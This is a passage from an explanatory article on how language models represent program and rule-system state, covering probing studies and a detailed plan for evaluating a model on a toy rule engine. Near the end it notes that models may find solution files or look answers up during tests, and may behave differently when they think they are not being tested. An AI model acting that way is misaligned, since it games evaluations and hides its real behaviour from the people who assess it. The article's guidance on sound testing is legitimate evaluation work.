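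Networks did well at this when the robot had only two positions, but less well as the number rose to five, although they still made only legal moves. With five positions, the Transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, training on the game didn't help the Transformer treat identical boards alike. It scored 0.70 with training and 0.71 without.

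The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with the earlier results on Othello-GPT, because a network may use information about the board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns a different task.

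The same study trained a network to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = Gm₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19m₁, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law every time.

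These failures show that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without having a general law to apply elsewhere. They don't rule out a network learning the law from orbits. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered it after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion.

### Models trained on program runs

Othello-GPT and the Karel network had to infer the states between moves or commands, whereas the training data for Meta's Code World Model (CWM) included the intermediate states of running programs. According to *CWM*, Meta recorded more than 120 million Python functions as they ran. Each record alternates between the line being executed and the values of the local variables. CWM later predicted 96.9% of the variable states and 96.5% of the lines exactly on the functions in CRUXEval.

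Since CWM writes down the state after each line, a tester can read the state without a probe and intervene by editing the text. *Debugging code world models* describes such an experiment with programs that rearrange the values of five variables up to 128 times. Without help, CWM did very badly beyond 64 steps. It usually miscopied the next line of the program, which made every later state wrong too. When the tester supplied the correct line at each step, CWM was right about 90% of the time after 128 steps, or about 99.9% accurate per step. CWM could therefore apply the rule for assignment reliably, but it failed to keep track of which line came next.

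CWM made no errors on the 70 programs that nested five functions and used numbers, lists or other non-text data. On text, it got 75% of programs right with two nested functions, but only 25% with five. It was right about 95% of the time on the same text functions one at a time, so if its errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the deepest programs right. As with `rstrip`, tokens are a likely cause. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but the tokens for "a-.-.b" don't include it, so CWM failed to find the separator there.

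A record of a run can teach a model what each line does, but no finite record shows that a program will run forever. Meta tested whether models could identify such programs, using 230 programs, half of which never stop. For those, a correct answer also had to name an input that makes the program run forever. CWM scored 94% when it reasoned in writing, but so did Qwen3-32B, a model without Meta's training on traces. When CWM answered directly, it scored 37%, less than the 50% it would have got by always answering that the program stops. Written reasoning seems to have mattered more here than training on millions of runs.

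### Right inside, wrong in the output

The earlier work on multiple-choice questions found that a probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model that gives a wrong one. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, traced how this happens in 16 models that predicted the single-digit results of short Python programs. At each layer, they used a probe to test whether the answer was readable from the hidden state. They also moved the hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, then ran the model's remaining layers to test whether the model itself could turn that state into the answer.

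In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer became readable about 11 layers before the model could use it. The model reached a usable right answer but still gave a wrong one in 25.4% of programs with two arithmetic steps and 47.5% of those with four. When function calls were nested three deep instead of one, the answer usually still became readable, but it became usable much less often.

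For programs where the model had reached a usable answer and then lost it, Chen, Guo and colleagues restored the earlier state at a later layer. This corrected the model's answer for 47.8% of these programs on average. The figure is high partly because they used the right answer to choose which state to restore, and chose one from which the model could already produce that answer. With 28 layers and only ten digits, some states will also have passed both tests by luck. The main findings still held when a state had to pass at two or three layers in a row.

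A more controlled experiment compared programs that used a loop with programs that wrote out the same steps one by one. Qwen2.5-Coder did better with the loops. The experiment then copied the output of part of two late layers from the loop run into the matching written-out run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the score for the right answer, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong outputs. Copying from an unrelated program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none, so the copied layers evidently contributed to the difference.

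Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, warn against using a probe's success to infer where a model went wrong. Suppose the right answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the hidden state contains it exactly. The model gives the answer 0 a score of 0 and the answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. When Z is 1, the model is wrong but a probe of the hidden state is right. The scores still contain the right answer, because the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The probe's success therefore does not show that the last step discarded the answer.

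Interventions need similar care, because they can produce the right answer by a route that the model doesn't take on its own. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave a small model lists that paired names with tasks, then asked for one person's task. Pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of the model's 271 errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. They point out that this doesn't show the model normally uses the same direction in its hidden state.

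Other evidence concerns types, the categories such as "number" or "text" to which values in a program belong. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) reports that harmless edits to a program could make code models predict the wrong type, and that adding a suitable vector to their hidden states restored the right one. Vectors calculated from Python programs also corrected mistakes in TypeScript, and vice versa. The models had therefore learned something about types that wasn't tied to one language's notation, although harmless edits could still mislead them.

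### From small networks to large models

Internal evidence is most useful when two explanations predict the same answers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that models that learned to follow objects through a series of rearrangements consistently learned one of two mechanisms. The researchers identified these by probing and altering the hidden states. Knowing the mechanism can suggest inputs on which a model will fail. It can also help distinguish a model that never computed a result from one that computed it and then lost it, and these failures might need different repairs.

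To find a feature in a model's hidden state, a researcher usually has to decide in advance what to look for. Finding the feature also doesn't show how the model turns it into an output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this work, researchers try to explain that by identifying the whole circuit behind a behaviour. None of the studies of large code models described here found a complete circuit for running a program.

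The clearest results come from small networks trained from scratch on a single system. The Karel network was trained on half a million programs in one language with five commands. A commercial model may get a rule system for the first time in a prompt, and has to apply it with the same mechanisms it uses for everything else. It may store the system's state in several places, or have no separate place for it. Reasoning models can also write down the state as they work, so editing one hidden state may have no effect if the model can still use what it wrote earlier.

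Findings can change even between fairly small models. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared two ways of reading the paired tasks and found the same trend during training in models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. At 6.9 billion, the trend went the other way, though not significantly. Their probes did little better than guessing in the two smallest models. Chen, Guo and colleagues limit their explanation of the loop results to one model and one kind of program because the parts responsible for related effects varied between model families.

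Failures in one model may not generalize to others either. The incoherent map of Manhattan came from a network trained only on taxi directions, so it is weak evidence about a large reasoning model given the rules in its prompt. Most of these methods also require access to hidden states, which companies don't provide for their strongest models. Outside testers can still run the compression and distinction tests on these models, for example by asking which continuations are possible after two different histories that lead to the same state.

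## Combining the tests to judge one model on one rule system

Someone deciding whether a model can maintain a rule system will usually see only the model's answers, but can still combine the behavioural tests into one experiment that gives the model the same tasks in several versions. The toy system is small enough to illustrate this plan, which works for any rule engine the tester can run and alter.

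The tester first has to decide what the experiment measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 published tests of language models in *Measuring what Matters* and recommended defining the ability precisely and scoring its parts separately. Here the ability is working out what a stated set of rules does in short cases, including after one of the system's principles changes. Long runs would also test care and memory, so each case should finish within a few cycles.

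### Predictions that habit gets wrong

The toy system has three main principles. Any rule can fire once its conditions match, the matching rule with the most conditions goes first, and derived facts disappear when their support does. Two short lists of rules are enough to test all three. The first list is about delivery:

- Rule D: IF order and no van, THEN add "bike".
- Rule E: IF order and member and no bike, THEN add "van".

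The second is about packing:

- Rule F: IF packed, THEN add "shipped".
- Rule G: IF order, THEN add "packed".

| Principle | Case | Correct final facts | Answer from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Packing list, given "order" | packed, shipped | packed (reads the list once, from top to bottom) |
| Choice by number of conditions | Delivery list, given "order" and "member" | van | bike (takes the first rule that matches) |
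| Withdrawal | The same, but a clerk then removes "member" | bike | van (expects facts to stay) |

In the last case, "van" loses its support when the membership lapses, and Rule D can then fire. Nothing about shops suggests that members get a van, so a model can't get these answers from general knowledge. Each wrong answer also points to a particular habit.

Before giving the tasks to a model, the tester should check that they catch known mistakes. In the discussion of Rule K, four points of the definition could each be read correctly or backwards, which gave sixteen possible systems. The tester can program all sixteen, add one that reads the list only once, and run them on every task, cutting off any that never stop. If a wrong reading gets most of the answers right, the set needs more tasks that this reading gets wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language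 Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses such positive controls, which are cases where the tester already knows there is an effect to find.

### Five versions of each task

The tester writes a program that generates 100 tasks. Each has a few rules, some given facts, and one later change to the given facts. Every task then gets five versions, all with the full definition of the toy system in the prompt:

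- Original: the rules as written.
- Renamed: every fact has a new name throughout, chosen so that the names are easy to tell apart.
- New symbols: unfamiliar signs replace IF, THEN, "add", "and" and "no", and the prompt defines them.
- Changed principle: the original, plus the sentence "Amendment: step 4 no longer applies, so derived facts stay in memory permanently."
- Control: the original, plus the sentence "Amendment: step 4 now also writes a log, which no rule can read."

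The two amendments are the same length and in the same place, but only the first affects the answer. The tester should keep only tasks whose answers differ with and without step 4, so that a model that ignores the first amendment will get every prediction wrong in the changed version. Most rule systems keep the facts that their rules add, so a model that relies on what it learned from those systems will instead fail the original version and pass the changed one.

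The control shows whether an extra sentence disturbs the model, but not whether the model read the sentence, since a model can ignore the log and still answer correctly. To check this, once the model has answered, the tester can ask it what the amendment said.

Each new symbol should be a single token. In the test by Thimmaiah and colleagues, rare characters raised the median length of the machine-generated programs from 9,183 tokens to 19,016.

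### Four questions about each task

For the first question, the model has to write working rules from a description of what they should achieve and the names to use, and the tester runs those rules on several hidden sequences of given facts. When derived facts persist, some requests become impossible, such as turning off a warning light, because rules in the toy system can only add facts. The tester has to remove these requests. Other requests have a solution that works with or without step 4, so a model can satisfy them without noticing the amendment. The tester should therefore expect a smaller drop on this question than on predictions.

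For the second question, the model has to predict what the system will do, for example which derived facts are in memory after the first cycle and which are there at the end. Running the toy system gives the right answers.

For a diagnosis, the model sees a list of rules and its purpose, and must say whether the list can fail. If it can, the model must give a sequence of facts that makes it fail and then repair the rules. The grader runs both the sequence and the repair, so the model doesn't have to name a faulty line. Suppose the list should choose exactly one vehicle, and "no bike" has been deleted from Rule E. A member's order first adds "bike", because Rules D and E now tie and D is higher. Rule E then adds "van", and "bike" loses its support. The original version removes "bike", so the list still works there, but if derived facts persist, the customer ends up with both vehicles. Some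 of the lists should have no fault, or a model could do well by always reporting one.

Explanations are the hardest to grade by behaviour, because a fluent paragraph may make no definite prediction. The tester can instead ask for the exact condition under which "bike" will be in memory at the end. The answer "when there is an order and the customer is not a member" is correct for every set of starting facts, but wrong for a customer who joins after the system has chosen a bike, because "bike" is already in memory and prevents Rule E from firing. A program can check the model's condition against every starting memory and every possible single later change. Writing exact conditions is a separate skill, so the tester should first check that the model can do it for a trivial list.

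The tester should ask each question in a fresh conversation. With 100 tasks, five versions of each and four questions per version, one complete run takes 2,000 answers. The tester should report the four scores separately. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of the same ability should give scores that correlate across models. A tester with only one model can't check for this correlation, so can't assume that the four scores measure a single ability.

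### Tools and the source of the rules

The main experiment should forbid tools. A model that can run code may write an interpreter for the toy system, which would be useful to know about but is a different ability, as the agents' libraries for Brainfuck showed. The tester can allow code in a second experiment and report it separately. In that experiment, the tester should delete the model's files after each task, or one faulty interpreter could spoil all 100 answers. Internet access should be off in both experiments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that models may look up answers online or find solution files left in the test environment.

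For an established system such as Soar, the tester can add a sixth version that leaves the definition out of the prompt. Comparing the model's results on this version and the original shows how much it knows from memory. This matters if users won't include the definition in every prompt.

### How many tasks and how many runs

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so one run mixes its ability with chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that if the model's chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running each task five times cuts the variance of its average score by 53% compared with one run. Even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which tasks the tester chose. Five runs are therefore reasonable, and further effort is better put into adding tasks. Miller advises against lowering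 the model's temperature, the setting for how much its answers vary, just to reduce this noise, because that also changes the behaviour being tested.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two versions at the usual 5% level, the tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single task. Suppose the model does better on the original in 12% of tasks and on the other version in 2%. The difference δ is then 0.10, V is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, and n is about 102. Detecting a difference of 5 points with the same amount of disagreement would take about 430 tasks. An experiment with 100 tasks can find a large effect of changing a principle, but it will often miss a small effect of renaming.

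If the 100 tasks are 20 templates with five variants each, the tester should treat the template as the unit of analysis. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that handles paired, grouped and repeated results.

### A human comparison group

Removing step 4 might make the tasks harder for anyone. Testing people is the only direct way to check this, but just 32.4% of the tests in Bean and colleagues' review included a human comparison.

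People would remember a task from one version to the next, so nobody should see the same task twice. Twenty-five programmers could each answer 20 prediction questions, four from each version, which covers every version of every task once. They should have the definition beside them, and paper to work on because the model can write out its reasoning. Each should get the tasks in random order, because people improve with practice, while a model in a fresh conversation does not. Reports that follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and what resources they could use. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) has a fuller checklist.

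### Keeping the tasks private

The tester can publish the toy system's definition but should keep the tasks and answers private. The tester also needs separate tasks for trying out prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes tuning prompts on the final test items as one of the most common and serious mistakes. Since a program generates the tasks, the tester can easily make 50 extra ones and leave the 100 test tasks untouched until the prompt is final.

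The tester should also write down in advance which comparisons matter, how large a loss would matter, and what counts as solving a task. Here a task counts as solved if the model is right in at least three of five runs. This threshold measures what the model usually does, whereas requiring only one success in five would measure what it can do at its best.

### Two invented results

Suppose two models take the test. The figures below are invented and cover only the prediction questions. "Lost" tasks are those the model solved in the original version but not in the other, and "gained" tasks are the reverse.

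| Version | First model: solved | Lost, gained | Change in points (95% interval) | Second model: solved | Lost, gained | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | – | – | 90 | – | – |
| Renamed | 88 | 5, 3 | −2 (−8.0 to 4.1) | 87 | 6, 3 | −3 (−9.3 to 3.4) |
| New symbols | 80 | 13, 3 | −10 (−17.7 to −1.9) | 86 | 7, 3 | −4 (−10.5 to 2.7) |
| Changed principle | 52 | 41, 3 | −38 (−48.1 to −26.4) | 84 | 9, 3 | −6 (−13.0 to 1.2) |
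| Control | 89 | 4, 3 | −1 (−6.7 to 4.8) | 89 | 4, 3 | −1 (−6.7 to 4.8) |

The totals alone aren't enough to calculate these intervals. The tester needs the lost and gained tasks, because a fall from 90 to 80 could mean 10 lost and none gained, or 20 lost and 10 gained. The most common formulas also work badly with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain a model's true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The table uses a correction by Bonett and Price, which Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, set out. With L tasks lost, G gained and n in total, the interval is

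(G − L) ÷ (n + 2) ± 1.96 ÷ (n + 2) × √(L + G + 2 − (L − G)² ÷ (n + 2))

For the first model with new symbols, this is −10 ÷ 102 ± 1.96 ÷ 102 × √(18 − 100 ÷ 102), or −9.8 ± 7.9 points. The correction moves the centre slightly towards zero.

### What the first result supports

The first model does well until the principle changes, then loses 38 points. Chance can't explain a loss of that size, and neither can the extra sentence, which lowered the score by about one point in the control. If the model solved 40 tasks only in the control and three only in the changed version, the direct comparison gives a loss of 37 points, with an interval from 25.5 to 47.1.

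The loss also can't come from a general expectation about rule systems, because that expectation would be that facts persist, and the amendment makes them persist. The model seems to follow the toy system as first described and often fails to apply the amendment throughout.

We can test this by examining the model's answers to the 48 tasks it failed in the changed version. If about 40 of them are exactly what the original definition would produce, the model was still applying step 4. If the answers are scattered, the tasks may have become harder, since more facts stay in memory and affect later rules. A similar loss among the human group would also suggest that the tasks became harder.

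If the model is right in about half of the repeated runs on nearly every task, it probably applies the amendment unreliably. If it is always right on some tasks and always wrong on others, the tester should look for what the failed tasks have in common, such as a "no" condition. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a method for separating variation between runs of the same task from variation between tasks.

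The experiment doesn't show whether the model has trouble with persistence in particular or with any amendment that contradicts an earlier rule. The tester can find out by reversing the order, so that the definition says derived facts persist and the amendment introduces withdrawal. If the model again follows the earlier rule, the problem is with amendments. Rewriting step 4, instead of cancelling it in a later sentence, might then be enough to fix the problem.

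The 10-point loss with new symbols is less certain. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a version of the McNemar test, which measures how surprising a split as uneven as 13 to 3 would be if losses and gains were equally likely. It gives a p-value of 0.013. But the tester has made four comparisons with the original, so at least one is more likely to look significant by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) argues that such comparisons need a correction as well as pairing. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125, and the p-value is slightly above that. The effect may well be real, but confirming it would take another set of tasks. The 38-point loss remains significant under any reasonable correction.

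An engineer could use this model to predict what the existing rules will do, but would have to retest it after a change to the engine before relying on it.

### What the second result supports

The second model still solves 84 tasks when derived facts persist. A model that ignored the amendment would have solved none, so this one must have used it on most of the tasks. Familiar names and keywords can't explain much of its success either. This is good evidence that the model works from the stated rules when it makes short predictions about this system.

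All four intervals include zero, but the one for the changed principle also includes a loss of 13 points. To show that any loss is small, the tester has to set a limit in advance and check that a 90% interval stays within it. Bisharat and colleagues used this method with a limit of 5 points when they compared random names with meaningful ones. With a limit of 10 points, the control passes, since its 90% interval runs from −5.8 to 3.9, but the changed principle doesn't, because its interval runs from −11.8 to 0.1. At the same rates of loss and gain, the tester would need a little over 200 tasks to bring that interval within the limit.

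The experiment also changed only one principle. The model might handle persistent facts correctly and still fail when the rule with the fewest conditions goes first. Testing this would require a second experiment with different tasks, chosen so that the new order affects the answer. Even then, the results would apply only to tasks like those the generator produces, with a few rules and a few cycles. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The intervals in the table are for the second kind of accuracy, but they don't cover lists of 500 rules.

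A model's prediction score doesn't measure whether it can write rules. If it scored 84 on predictions but 50 on working rules in the changed version, the tester should first check whether the requests were harder to satisfy, and then whether the model wrote rules that fit the original definition.

### Mistakes that spoil the test

Many mistakes in the design leave traces in the results.

| Mistake | How it shows |
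|---|---|
| Some tasks have the same answer with and without step 4 | A program that ignores the amendment scores above zero in the changed version |
| The grader requires names that the task doesn't state | Rules fail in the renamed version but behave correctly when run |
| The limit on answer length is too low | Answers break off, most often with new symbols |
| The provider altered the model between versions | A second run of the original scores differently from the first |
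| One conversation contained two versions of a task | Scores depend on which version came first |
| The tester adjusted the prompt on the test tasks | The score falls on newly generated tasks in every version |
| The model had already seen the tasks | The score on the original tasks is higher than on new ones, often with very short reasoning |
| The tester counted variants of one template as separate tasks | The intervals widen when the tester analyses whole templates |
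| The definition is ambiguous | Careful people and strong models agree on the same "wrong" answer |

Running the original version twice takes little extra work, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the result varies when nothing has changed. If the provider changes something during testing, mixing the five versions together instead of running them one after another spreads the effect evenly across them.

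The tester should read a sample of answers from every version, including correct answers, because some mistakes don't show in the scores. A model may list the right facts in a format that the grader can't read, or give the right answer after reasoning that contradicts it. Some models also remark that they are probably being tested. The tester should report these remarks, since a model may behave differently when it thinks it isn't being tested.

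The toy system's definition is ambiguous about what happens when someone removes a given fact that a rule also supports. Suppose "member" is a given fact, and a rule also adds "member" for anyone on the staff. If a clerk removes the given fact for a customer on the staff, one careful reader may conclude that the customer is still a member because the rule still supports the fact. Another may conclude that the customer is no longer a member because the clerk removed the fact and the rule can't fire again while its conditions continue to hold. The tester has to settle the point in the prompt or leave such tasks out.
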